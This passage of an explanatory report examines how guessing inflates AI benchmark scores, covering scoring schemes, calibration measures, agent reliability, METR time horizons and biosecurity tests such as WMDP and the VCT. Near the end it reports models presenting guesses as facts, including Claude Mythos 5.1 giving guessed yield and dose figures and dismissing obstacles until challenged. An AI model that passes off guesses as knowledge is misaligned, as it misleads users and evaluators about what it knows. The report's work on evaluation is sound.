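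Elimination changed the ranking most. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tied for first on accuracy but came 18th under elimination, while GPT-OSS-20B rose from 24th to 14th. However, 19 of the 31 models had accuracies between 96% and 98.1%, so a small change in score could move a model many places. The version without a penalty also rewards blind guessing, because an examinee who crosses out two of four options at random can expect a third of a point, compared with a quarter of a point for a blind guess under plain accuracy.

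Some of the reordering seems to come from replies that didn't fit the format. *Check The Scoreboard* converts the Brier score so that higher is better. On that scale, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0 when it had to give probabilities, despite an accuracy of 88.5%. Equal probabilities for all options would normally score higher, so the scoring program probably couldn't use the model's replies. GLM-4.6 had 97% accuracy but scored 0.48. Without these two models, the correlation for the Brier score rises from 0.86 to about 0.91, close to the effect of rewording the prompt.

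The prompt for this scheme didn't include the squared-error formula either. It stated that putting more weight on the correct answer would earn a higher score, which is also true under the rule that rewards exaggeration.

Second attempts revealed more on SuperGPQA, where questions have up to ten options. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 each answered about 39% of questions correctly under plain scoring. Their answer-until-correct scores were 0.81 and 0.83, compared with the roughly 0.66 expected if they had guessed blindly after every wrong answer. This suggests that they had partial knowledge of many questions they first got wrong, though they may also have worked out some answers only after learning that their first attempt had failed.

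A low score on this scheme is harder to interpret. GPT-5 Nano changed its answer less often than any other model on ARC after being told it was wrong, so it could lose points for ignoring feedback as well as for lacking knowledge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.29 on SuperGPQA, below its ordinary accuracy of 36%. Each correct first attempt earns a full point, so it would have scored at least 0.36 if its first attempts had been as accurate as usual. The repeated-attempt test must have changed its answers or produced replies that the program couldn't score.

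The researchers also looked for contradictions between schemes. A model shouldn't cross out the option it chose, and it should give that option at least as much probability as any other. Within a family of models, larger models and those that reason before answering usually contradicted themselves less. But each result comes from a single run, and some models change their answers even when the prompt stays the same, so a contradiction may be random variation.

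Answer-until-correct rankings agreed best with the Arena leaderboard of user preferences. In one comparison of GPT and open models on ARC, the correlation was 0.86, compared with 0.79 for plain accuracy. A variant in which the model judged its own first answer reached 0.89. The researchers attribute this to users liking models that adapt well to feedback. The correlation makes the scheme useful for predicting popularity, but it is weak evidence that the scheme measures knowledge better, because a model can adapt well to feedback without knowing more. A more direct test would check whether the scheme predicts which models can answer the same questions without answer options.

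### Calibration and sensitivity

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. To calculate it, an evaluator groups answers by stated confidence, measures the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

Cacioli (2026) compares two imaginary models in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* One reports 90% confidence on every question and is right 90% of the time, so its calibration error is zero. The other is right 80% of the time and reports 95% confidence on its right answers and 60% on its wrong ones. Its calibration error is $0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.60 = 0.16$. The second model is worse by this measure, but only its confidence shows which answers to trust.

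The second model's confidence has high sensitivity, which means it separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of sensitivity is AUROC, which was also used for semantic entropy. AUROC is the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counted as half. It is 0.5 for Cacioli's first model and 1 for the second. If A reports 100% on the answers it knows and 25% on its guesses, its AUROC is 0.93. It can't reach 1 because A's correct guesses have the same confidence as its wrong ones. B's AUROC is 0.5.

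A model that knows nothing can still be calibrated, because if it guesses blindly on four-option questions and always reports 25% confidence, its calibration error is zero. Calibration therefore can't replace accuracy, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) recommends reporting the two together. The paper reviewed the developers' reports on nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them.

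Poor calibration is much easier to repair than poor sensitivity. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiments with four models, stated confidence had calibration errors of 0.16–0.27. The researchers cut these to 0.005–0.032 by replacing each confidence level with the share of answers at that level that were right on a separate set of questions. But AUROC, which measures sensitivity, was only 0.53–0.60, and relabelling the levels couldn't improve it because that doesn't change which answers the model is more confident about.

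### How much of its evidence does a model use?

AUROC also depends on how difficult the task is. When questions offer clear evidence, a model can more easily recognise its occasional mistakes, so a high AUROC may reflect an easy test. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, can account for this.

Suppose a model labels sentences as positive or negative. The theory treats the evidence from each sentence as a point on a line, with one bell curve for positive sentences and another of equal width for negative ones. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is $d'$:

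$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of positive sentences that the model labels positive, $F$ is the share of negative sentences that it labels positive, and $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. If $H$ is 84% and $F$ is 16%, $d'$ is about 2.

A second quantity, meta-$d'$, is the $d'$ that an ideal observer would need to produce the same relationship between confidence and correctness as the model. The M-ratio is meta-$d'$ divided by $d'$, so if $d'$ is 2 and meta-$d'$ is 1.5, the M-ratio is 0.75. A ratio below 1 means that the model's confidence captures only part of the evidence behind its answers.

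Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, measured M-ratios for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether a "the" had been removed. With 10,000 to 20,000 sentences per task, the M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so the models' confidence was informative but never ideal.

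In these experiments, AUROC mostly followed $d'$, with a correlation of 0.9. Mistral's confidence on the speech-or-writing task had a higher M-ratio than DeepSeek's on the positive-or-negative task, but a lower AUROC. Evaluators who compare AUROC across different tests can therefore mistake an easy test for good self-assessment.

The M-ratio depends on $d'$, which requires a choice between two alternatives, so Cacioli argues that the ratio doesn't suit open-ended questions. Researchers have sometimes applied it to such questions by treating "correct" and "incorrect" as the two alternatives. Both $d'$ and meta-$d'$ then come from the same table of confidence and correctness, so the ratio stays near 1 however well or badly the model judges its own answers. Cacioli used this method in an earlier version of the paper and later withdrew the method.

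The replacement measures how much of the uncertainty about correctness the model's confidence removes:

$$\frac{I(\text{correctness};\ \text{confidence})}{H(\text{correctness})}$$

The numerator is the amount of information that confidence gives about whether an answer is right, and the denominator is the total uncertainty about whether it is right. The ratio is 0 if confidence gives no information and 1 if it always reveals whether the answer is right.

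Cacioli applied this to four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using the average log-probability of each answer's tokens as its confidence. On TriviaQA, Gemma 2 was the most accurate, at 63%, but had the least informative confidence, at 0.15. Llama 3 without instruction training was the least accurate, at 48%, but had the most informative confidence, at 0.30. The instruction-trained Llama 3 was in between on both, at 58% and 0.26. When Cacioli kept only the half of each model's answers with the highest confidence, the instruction-trained Llama 3 overtook Gemma 2, with 83% accuracy compared to 80%.

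An earlier version of the study reported that more accurate models always had less informative confidence, but this pattern was largely due to marking errors. The scoring program often rejected correct answers inside longer sentences, and it missed 53% of one model's correct answers but only 26% of another's. After a correction, the pattern weakened on TriviaQA and disappeared on a second dataset. Marking errors still limit how well confidence can be measured, because people judged about 18% of the answers the corrected program rejected to be correct.

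### How the evaluator obtains the confidence

Models rarely use a whole confidence scale. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 on questions about academic subjects, mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common ratings accounted for 78–92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated its confidence at 100 on 68% of questions but was right on only 79% of those. An evaluator who counted every answer rated 100 as known would therefore considerably overestimate the model's knowledge.

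The confidence scale also affects the M-ratio. All six models had higher ratios when they rated their confidence from 0 to 20, though the gain was often small, such as from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2. On a scale from 60 to 100, GPT-5.2's ratio fell to 0.69. Dai and Wang defined $d'$ by correctness, the practice Cacioli criticises, so these ratios aren't comparable with Servajean and Servajean's. The clustering on a few numbers doesn't depend on how $d'$ is defined.

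Token probabilities avoid the round numbers, but they depend on the text that precedes the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept the answers of five open models fixed and measured their token probabilities in different contexts. After a plain question, the average probability was 0.15 and AUROC was 0.57. After the prompt that had originally produced the answers, which also included a request for a confidence rating, they were 0.73 and 0.76. The models' stated confidence in the same answers had an AUROC of 0.70, which is better than token probability in the first context and worse in the second. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the change of context clearly reversed which measure was better.

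A model whose stated confidence has low sensitivity may still have information about its errors. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' internal activity contained a well-calibrated estimate of accuracy that was almost unrelated to the activity behind their stated confidence. Adjusting the stated number to match the internal estimate reduced calibration error.

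The language of the test can also affect how token probabilities and stated confidence compare. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested both on translated MMLU questions. Their calibration errors were about equal in English, but in African languages the error was 0.43 for token probabilities and 0.56 for stated confidence. An evaluator who checked only the English version would have missed this difference.

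## Does guessing also inflate scores on reasoning and practical tasks?

Models can also guess on problems that have no answer options. For example, a model asked for the sum of the first 50 odd numbers can notice that the first few sums are 1, 4, 9 and 16, guess 50², or 2,500, and be right without proving anything. A benchmark that checks only the final number can't distinguish this guess from a derivation. The same approach fails on other problems. When every pair of points on a circle is joined by a straight line, one to five points divide the inside of the circle into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. A model that guesses the number keeps doubling would answer 32 for six points, but the correct answer is 31.

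### Right answers without a valid proof

*Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026) tested five models on 200 tasks each, in which they decided whether pairs of programs were equivalent and tried to write formal proofs. The models decided correctly on 906 of the 1,000 tasks but produced only 564 accepted proofs, so on at least 342 tasks a model gave the right answer without an accepted proof.

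Blind guessing explains only part of this gap. If a model either knows the answer or guesses blindly between the two options, 94 wrong decisions imply about 94 correct guesses. Partial understanding may account for some of the rest, but a model can also understand why two programs are equivalent and still make a slip in the formal proof. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that almost all models scored near zero under strict marking, apart from Gemini 3.1 at 44% and GPT-5.2 at 12%. It attributes most failures by strong models to procedural slips rather than crude errors in reasoning or planning. A rejected proof is therefore weak evidence that the model guessed its answer.

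Models can also get a program's output right while misreporting the steps. The equivalence study used two small programming languages, one of which inverted the usual conditions for running a piece of code. Qwen predicted both programs' outputs correctly on 96% of pairs in one language and 91% in the other. But the models' average score for reporting how often each rule applied fell from 97% to 78% when the conditions were inverted. Qwen had the fewest accepted proofs, 80 out of 200.

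In late 2026, the gap between correct final answers and accepted proofs is small for the best models and large for others. Sol, an OpenAI model, had 188 of its 200 proofs accepted, while Opus came second with 109. AI systems have also produced computer-checked proofs of major open problems. A lucky final answer can't pass such a check, because every step has to follow from earlier ones. But we can't tell from a finished proof how many attempts failed before it, so we can't infer much about how often the same system would succeed on its first try.

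### When a guess is as good as knowledge

If a model has a probability $p$ of success on each try and the tries are independent, then over $k$ tries

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad P(\text{all succeed}) = p^k$$

If each try has a 70% chance of success, at least one of five tries succeeds 99.8% of the time, but all five succeed only 17% of the time. The first figure matters when something, such as a proof checker or thorough software tests, can pick out the successful try. Model B, which has a 70% chance on every question, would then be almost as useful as a model that knows all the answers. Even a model with a 10% chance per try would succeed at least once in 50 tries 99.5% of the time.

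The checker has to be good, though, especially when few of the model's answers are right. Suppose it accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. If 10% of the model's answers are right, 69% of the accepted answers will be right. If only 1% are right, that share falls to 17%.

The second figure matters when a task consists of several steps and nobody catches mistakes along the way. If each of 100 steps has a 99% chance of success, all of them succeed only 37% of the time. If the model can detect a failed step and retry it once, a 70% chance of success per step rises to 91%, and the chance of completing five steps rises from 17% to 62%, or to 87% with two retries. These figures assume that the steps are independent, which real steps rarely are. An early mistake can make later ones more likely, but an agent may also notice the mistake later and repair it.

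This may help explain why models do so well on some long tasks. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, found in a June progress report that when progress was easy to verify, agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks. They were significantly weaker on tasks that required strategic judgement.

### One success or consistent success

An agent is a model that carries out a task with tools, such as a company's booking system. Benchmarks for agents increasingly report both pass@k, the share of tasks that the agent completes at least once in $k$ tries, and pass^k, the share it completes every time. On tasks with partial credit, both rates depend on the pass mark, the score at which a task counts as completed. *Claw-Eval* (2026) uses a pass mark of 0.75 and found that moving it by 0.05 either way hardly changed the pass^3 ranking, while raising it to 0.90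 changed the ranking more.

Evaluators can estimate the any-of-k rate for one task from $N$ runs with $C$ successes by working out how often a random set of $k$ runs would contain no success:

$$1 - \frac{\binom{N-C}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that this estimate is correct on average. The same reasoning gives $\binom{C}{k}/\binom{N}{k}$ for the all-of-k rate. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) raises the observed success rate to the power $k$, which overestimates the all-of-k rate when there are few runs. For a task with a true success rate of 50%, the chance of three successes in a row is 12.5%, but this method gives 25% on average with three runs.

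Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave 18 models 507 business tasks, such as processing a refund or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. After each run, a program checked whether the company's records were correct. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of single tries and completed 47.5% of tasks all 20 times. Kimi-K3 was fairly close on single tries, at 57.4%, and completed 93.9% of tasks at least once, but it completed only 17.6% all 20 times. The corresponding rates for the smaller Qwen3.8-27B were 51.7%, 89.4% and 10.9%.

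These figures show how success varies across tasks, which the average score does not. If Claude Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance on every task, it would complete only about 0.03% of tasks all 20 times. Its results look more like those of model A, which knows some answers and guesses the rest. It reliably completes nearly half of the tasks and succeeds about 36% of the time on the others. Kimi-K3's results are closer to those of model B. It sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on 76% of the tasks, with an average success rate of 52% on them.

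Even 20 successes don't rule out guessing, because most of the checks ignore how the agent reached the final state. The simulated customers reveal some facts only when asked, so an agent could pass by guessing one correctly instead of asking. If it makes the same guess every time, it could pass all 20 tries.

Retrying doesn't help when an agent keeps making the same mistake. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analysis, found that 11 of 13 agents never completed a task in its "divert" category on all three tries, and the best agent did so for 11% of them. It concludes that the failures recur, but the rate of success on all three tries can't establish this by itself. An agent with an independent 30% chance of success on each try would succeed on all three only 3% of the time, but at least once 66% of the time. Comparing these two rates can therefore distinguish random failures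 from recurring ones. On "stop" tasks, GPT-6 Astra's two rates were equal, so it succeeded on either all three tries or none of them for each task.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework* points out that the any-of-k rate describes only the current model and neither predicts nor limits its performance after training. A high rate therefore doesn't show that further training could make the successes routine.

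### Time horizons at different success rates

METR summarises agents' abilities by the length of task they can complete. It estimates how long each task takes a human expert, runs the agent six times on each task, and fits a curve that relates success to task length (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The horizon measures how difficult a task is for people, not how long the agent works.

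In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated the longest 50% horizon of public models at 27 hours in November 2026, using new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The update matters because METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its previous tasks.

The horizon is much shorter at higher success rates. METR's fitted curve has the form

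$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^s}$$

where $t$ is the task length, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $s$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For GPT-5, released in 2025, METR's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum comments. Those two values imply that $s$ is about 0.81, and the curve then gives the other values in the table.

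| Success rate | GPT-5's time horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | ≈9 minutes |
| 99% | ≈30 seconds |

The last row is an extrapolation and should not be taken literally. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result considerably. Even the 80% horizon isn't a fully separate measurement. Two numbers determine the whole curve, so better results on hard tasks can lower the 80% horizon (METR, 2026).

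The curve may also have the wrong shape. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Extending a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-5's 80% horizon lies in this flat region, where a small change in success rate can change the horizon substantially.

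The 50% success rate at a model's horizon is also an average across tasks, so the model's chance of success on a particular task of that length can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would help mainly with the mixed third.

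So a 50% horizon of 27 hours is evidence that a model can complete many software tasks that would take a person several working days, but not that it can be relied on for any one of them. An 80% horizon is a better guide to reliability, though the model still fails about one in five tasks of that length.

Neither horizon applies directly to ordinary work, where success is often harder to check. METR reports that agents perform substantially worse when people assess their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. In its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and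 none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

Data from inside AI companies also suggest shorter horizons. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and failed 75% of complex coding tasks for running its models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared such data with an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, extrapolated from benchmark scores for September. This horizon was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The ratios fell to 33 and 41 when Naam matched the models.

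Naam's 26.7 hours is probably too high, since METR's longest 50% horizon was 27 hours two months later. If the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons were the same as for GPT-5, the 80% horizon would be about 5 hours. That is still far longer than 12 minutes, but task length may not be the main reason for failures inside a company. If 15% of tasks were impossible for the agent whatever their length, it would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall.

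### Guesses in human baselines

People guess too, so a model's score may be no more inflated than the human score it is compared with. This is a fair point when both answer every question under the same rules, because correcting for guessing then doesn't change which one scores higher. But if human experts leave 20 of 100 four-option questions blank and the model answers all of them, the experts miss about five points that they would have earned by guessing blindly.

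METR tested people and models under different rules, according to a review on the blog emptysqua.re. The human testers earned extra for speed or success, and could fail by giving up, submitting a wrong answer or running out of time after eight hours. The models had no time limit and failed only by submitting wrong answers. METR then calculated each task's length as the geometric mean of the successful human times. If one person gets lucky with an unchecked solution after 40 minutes, and another spends 80 minutes and checks theirs, the task's official length is 57 minutes. Lucky human guesses can therefore make tasks look shorter, which lowers the models' time horizons.

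Leaving out failed attempts also makes horizons look shorter. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including them raised horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. However, METR's testers didn't know the projects beforehand, so they probably took longer than professionals would on their own work, which makes the models' horizons look longer.

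A fair comparison would give people and models the same instructions, tools and rewards, and count failures and abandoned attempts the same way for both. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, calls for developers to describe how they motivated the human participants and any important differences between the human and AI tests. One such difference is marking people only on questions in their own field.

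Consistency is harder to compare between models and people, because an evaluator can run a model 20 times from a fresh start, but a person remembers the task after the first try. If 20 people try the task once each and half succeed, the evaluator can't tell whether each person had an even chance of success or half of them knew exactly what to do and the rest had no idea.

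## What can safety assessments conclude from these scores?

Safety assessors use test scores to support three claims: that a model has hazardous knowledge, that it lacks such knowledge or has lost it, and that users can trust it to admit what it doesn't know. Guessing distorts all three. Lucky answers can make a model that knows very little look hazardous, and can make a developer's attempt to remove knowledge look less successful than it was. They also make a model look more honest, because a correct guess doesn't count as a failure to admit ignorance.

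Low scores can be misleading too. A model that refuses to answer, or whose partial knowledge isn't enough to favour the right option, may score like one with no relevant knowledge.

### Biology or the longest option

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) is a widely used public test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Its four-option questions cover facts related to weapons but harmless in themselves. Making a weapon also takes practical skills that the test doesn't measure, so a high score is only indirect evidence of danger.

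The biology part has 1,273 questions, and many contain the kind of cues that choices-only tests detect. *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) found that the longest option is right in 42% of the questions. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reported 46%, perhaps because it measured length differently. Options such as "All of the above" and "Both A and B" are also usually right.

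Farrell and colleagues tested gemma-2b-it, a small open model from Google, which got 44.0% of the questions right. That is well above the 25% expected from blind guessing, but someone who knows no biology could do about as well by always picking the longest option.

The researchers tried all 24 orders of the options to find the questions the model knew, and kept the 172 it got right every time. When they hid the question, the model still picked the right option in every order for 39 of the 172. The table shows that the model appears to know less as the standard gets stricter.

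| Way of counting | Questions | Share of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Right in the ordinary order | 560 | 44.0% |
| Corrected for guessing | ≈322 | 25.3% |
| Right in all 24 orders | 172 | 13.5% |
| Right in all 24 orders, but not with the question hidden | 133 | 10.4% |

The last row only approximates the number of known answers. The model may have used knowledge to pick the option on some of the other 39, and a bias toward one letter can make a small model answer wrongly in one order on a question it otherwise gets right. The number also depends on the cutoff. If correct answers in 20 of the 24 orders are enough, the model could answer 72 of the 172 without seeing the question.

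Reordering the answer options alone would not have exposed these cues, because a program that always picked the longest option would get about 535 questions right in all 24 orders, three times as many as the model did.

Hiding the question doesn't expose every cue either. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, give an example from the cybersecurity part. It asks what the "max_len" setting does in LibFuzzer, a program for testing software. The right answer is that it sets the maximum length of a test input. A model can guess this from the setting's name, but only if it sees the question.

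### Two repaired versions

O'Brien and colleagues wanted to know whether a model would lack hazardous knowledge if it had never read text about biological threats. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on ordinary data and some on data with that text filtered out. Because a model can easily score well on WMDP without the knowledge it is meant to test, they built two subsets of its biology questions to compare the models.

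To create the robust subset, the researchers gave the options without the question to three other models, Llama 3.3 70B (which scored 55%), Llama 4 Scout (51%) and OLMo 2 32B (50%). Llama 3.3's developers report that its training data ends before WMDP's release, so it probably hadn't memorised the answers. The researchers removed the 405 questions that all three models got right, leaving 868. If the models had succeeded independently, all three would have been right on only about 179 questions, so they evidently used many of the same cues or had some of the same knowledge.

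| Training data | All 1,273 questions | The 405 removed questions | The 868 robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

(The row for the strong filter doesn't quite add up. Its results on the two parts imply 39.3% overall.)

On the full test, the filtered models seem to have kept a fair amount of knowledge, scoring 20–22% after correction for guessing. On the robust subset, their corrected scores are only 12–13%, compared with 24% for the unfiltered model.

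Even 12% may be too high. The published figures imply that the three models used to select the questions would still score between 27% and 34% on the robust subset without seeing the questions. These scores are artificially low because the researchers removed the questions that all three models got right that way. A filtered model's 34% could therefore come largely from cues.

But the removed questions also tested some knowledge of biology. Filtering biology text out of the training data lowered accuracy on them by 17 to 24 points, more than on the robust questions. If models had answered them from shallow cues alone, the filtering should have made little difference. An assessor who discards every question that a model can answer without reading it therefore loses some evidence of knowledge.

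For the fill-in subset, the researchers attached each option to the question separately, calculated the probability that the model assigned to it, adjusted for length, and took the most probable option as the answer. They dropped 197 questions that make no sense without the full list, which left 1,076. Random guessing would still score 25%, but the model can't compare the options or identify the longest one, because it never processes them together.

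The filtered models scored at about chance on this subset, but 34–35% on the robust subset. The gap may come from skill at multiple choice, or from knowledge that is enough to recognise an answer but not to make it the most probable text. A fill-in score can also understate a model's knowledge, because the model may give more probability to a different wording of the correct answer.

O'Brien and colleagues also checked whether the filtered models did worse only because they had seen fewer multiple-choice questions. They gave the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one extra training on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents, filtered to remove relevant biology. Both models gained about 2 points on the robust subset, and the gap between them stayed at about 10 points, which is good evidence that the gap reflects knowledge.

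### What a score of 25% shows

A model that guesses blindly on all 1,273 questions won't score exactly 25%. The 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{1273}} \approx 0.024$$

so any score from about 22.6% to 27.4% is consistent with blind guessing. The margin is 2.9 points on the 868 robust questions. Sondej and Yang based their biology results on 112 questions, for which it is 8 points.

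A model that scores in this range may still know some of the answers. If it knew 40 of them and guessed blindly on the rest, its expected accuracy would be only 2.4 points above chance, which an assessor couldn't distinguish from luck. Those 40 answers might be unimportant, or they might include the few that matter most. False beliefs can hide even more knowledge. A model that knew 10% of the answers but got only 17% of the others right, because it tended to pick tempting distractors, would also score 25%.

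Equal accuracy can also hide differences in partial knowledge. Suppose one model guesses blindly on four-option questions, while another always narrows the options to two but picks the wrong one on three-quarters of the questions. Both score 25%, but if given a second attempt, the second model would correct all its errors while the first would still be guessing.

When Sondej and Yang removed cybersecurity knowledge from a model, its accuracy levelled off around chance, but the probability that it would generate the hazardous answer kept falling. Versions with almost the same accuracy therefore differed in how likely they were to produce that answer. Another variant of their method made a model much less likely to produce hazardous answers, but the model could still recognise them among the options. Sondej and Yang consider recognising the answers much less harmful than producing them, so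 multiple-choice accuracy would overstate the danger in that case.

A score of 25% on the full WMDP biology test is strange for a model that has lost only its knowledge of biology, since the cues should still help it score well above chance. A preference for one answer letter may help explain the result. After Farrell and colleagues applied an existing knowledge-removal method to gemma-2b-it, the model answered A on 62% of questions, up from 25%. A model that gives the same letter regardless of the question will score near chance even if it can still explain the facts in its own words.

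Reordering the options can also help distinguish ignorance from misinformation. With four options, a blind guesser is right in 6 of the 24 orders on average, while a model that has replaced one belief with another picks the same wrong option every time. A score significantly below chance is evidence of knowledge, because a model usually needs some information about the right answers to avoid them so often, although tempting distractors can also push a score below chance.

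### Formats that make guessing harder

Guessing is less likely to succeed on newer tests of hazardous knowledge. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. For each question, the model has to select all the correct answers from a list. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, the VCT is one of the three most common benchmarks in AI companies' assessments of biological risk.

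Suppose a question lists five statements, each equally likely to be true or false, and the model gets credit only if it judges all five correctly. If its judgements are independent, its chance of getting credit depends on its accuracy per statement as follows.

| Chance of judging one statement correctly | Chance of getting the whole question right |
|---|---|
| 50% (blind guessing) | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
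| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 95% | 77% |

A model that guesses blindly scores almost nothing, but so does a model with a fair amount of partial knowledge. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model knows little.

High scores are much more informative. Human experts average 22.1% on the VCT. In SecureBio's tests in April 2026, a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, higher than any of the experts. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports 58%. In the five-statement example, these three scores would correspond to about 74%, 88% and 90% accuracy per statement. Luck can't explain such results, so they support the claim that a model has hazardous knowledge far better than 44% on WMDP does. Small differences between models are less informative. Claude Opus 5 led Claude Mythos 5 by 59% to 56% on the old version of Anthropic's test software and trailed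 it by 55% to 59% on the new one.

LAB-Bench, a set of multiple-choice tests about laboratory research, adds an option stating that there is insufficient information to answer the question, so assessors can report coverage separately from accuracy. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 48 right, its coverage is 60% and its accuracy is 48%, but it is right on 80% of the questions it answers. This helps only if the model uses the option, and a model scored on accuracy alone gains nothing by choosing it. The option's wording is also awkward, because a model that doesn't know the answer may still correctly judge that the question contains enough information.

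Open-ended protocol questions have no answer options. They describe a laboratory procedure that has gone wrong, and the model has to explain how to fix it. A model might still try to score by listing every likely fault. SecureBio's World Class Biology test, which has 96 open questions about rare expert knowledge, discourages this with marking guides that state what an answer must and must not contain.

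Some of these formats appear in developers' reports from late 2026. Anthropic's September card uses the VCT and two long virology tasks. It lists neither WMDP nor LAB-Bench among its biology tests, although Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 included LAB-Bench. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), from October, lists a multi-select virology test, TroubleshootingBench and an open-ended version of ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols.

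OpenAI's November system card for GPT-6.2 adds a test called Bio-Probe. According to *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), the model reads the background to an unpublished experiment and estimates how likely the result is to support a hypothesis. The model can't have memorised the results, and its probabilities can show partial knowledge. But the test uses only 21 experimental results, so someone predicting them by tossing a coin could easily get anywhere from 6 to 15 right.

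### Refusals and unadmitted guesses

When refusals count as wrong answers, a knowledgeable model that refuses most hazardous questions gets a low score. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of SecureBio's questions about human pathogens, and GPT-5.4 refused 35%. On the questions they answered, both did better than GPT-5.5, which scored 64.7% and refused almost nothing. Leaving out refusals can overstate a model's knowledge if it refuses the questions it would find hardest. Opus 4's score without refusals is also based on less than a tenth of the test.

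Assessors can avoid much of this problem by testing a version of the model without safeguards. SecureBio had access to one for its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). Anthropic also used one for several of its tests, though the model still occasionally refused or underperformed.

A model's refusal doesn't show that it lacks the relevant knowledge. On one of SecureBio's tasks, GPT-5.5 typically submitted a partly correct answer even when it had declined to help.

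WMDP can't show whether a model will say it doesn't know, because every question requires the model to choose an option. Wrong answers reveal some guesses, but counting only those misses the lucky ones, which are about a quarter of all blind guesses. Tests that allow a model to abstain are more useful. Several leading models still guess on many of the questions they can't answer in those tests.

Models also present guesses as facts in longer scientific work. Experts who tested Claude Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic found yield and dose figures that were guesses. The model also gave optimistic plans and dismissed real obstacles until users challenged it. Its successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, has a similar weakness. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the newer model's card, which describes it as "poorly calibrated" about the novelty of ideas and the importance of technical details. A model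 that abstains sensibly on short factual questions may still fail to warn users about a guess in the middle of a long plan.

### False alarms and missed risks

Discounting guesses helps prevent false alarms. If an assessor treated gemma-2b-it's entire 44% score as knowledge, a developer might restrict a model that knows little about the subject, and biologists would lose a useful tool with no gain in safety.

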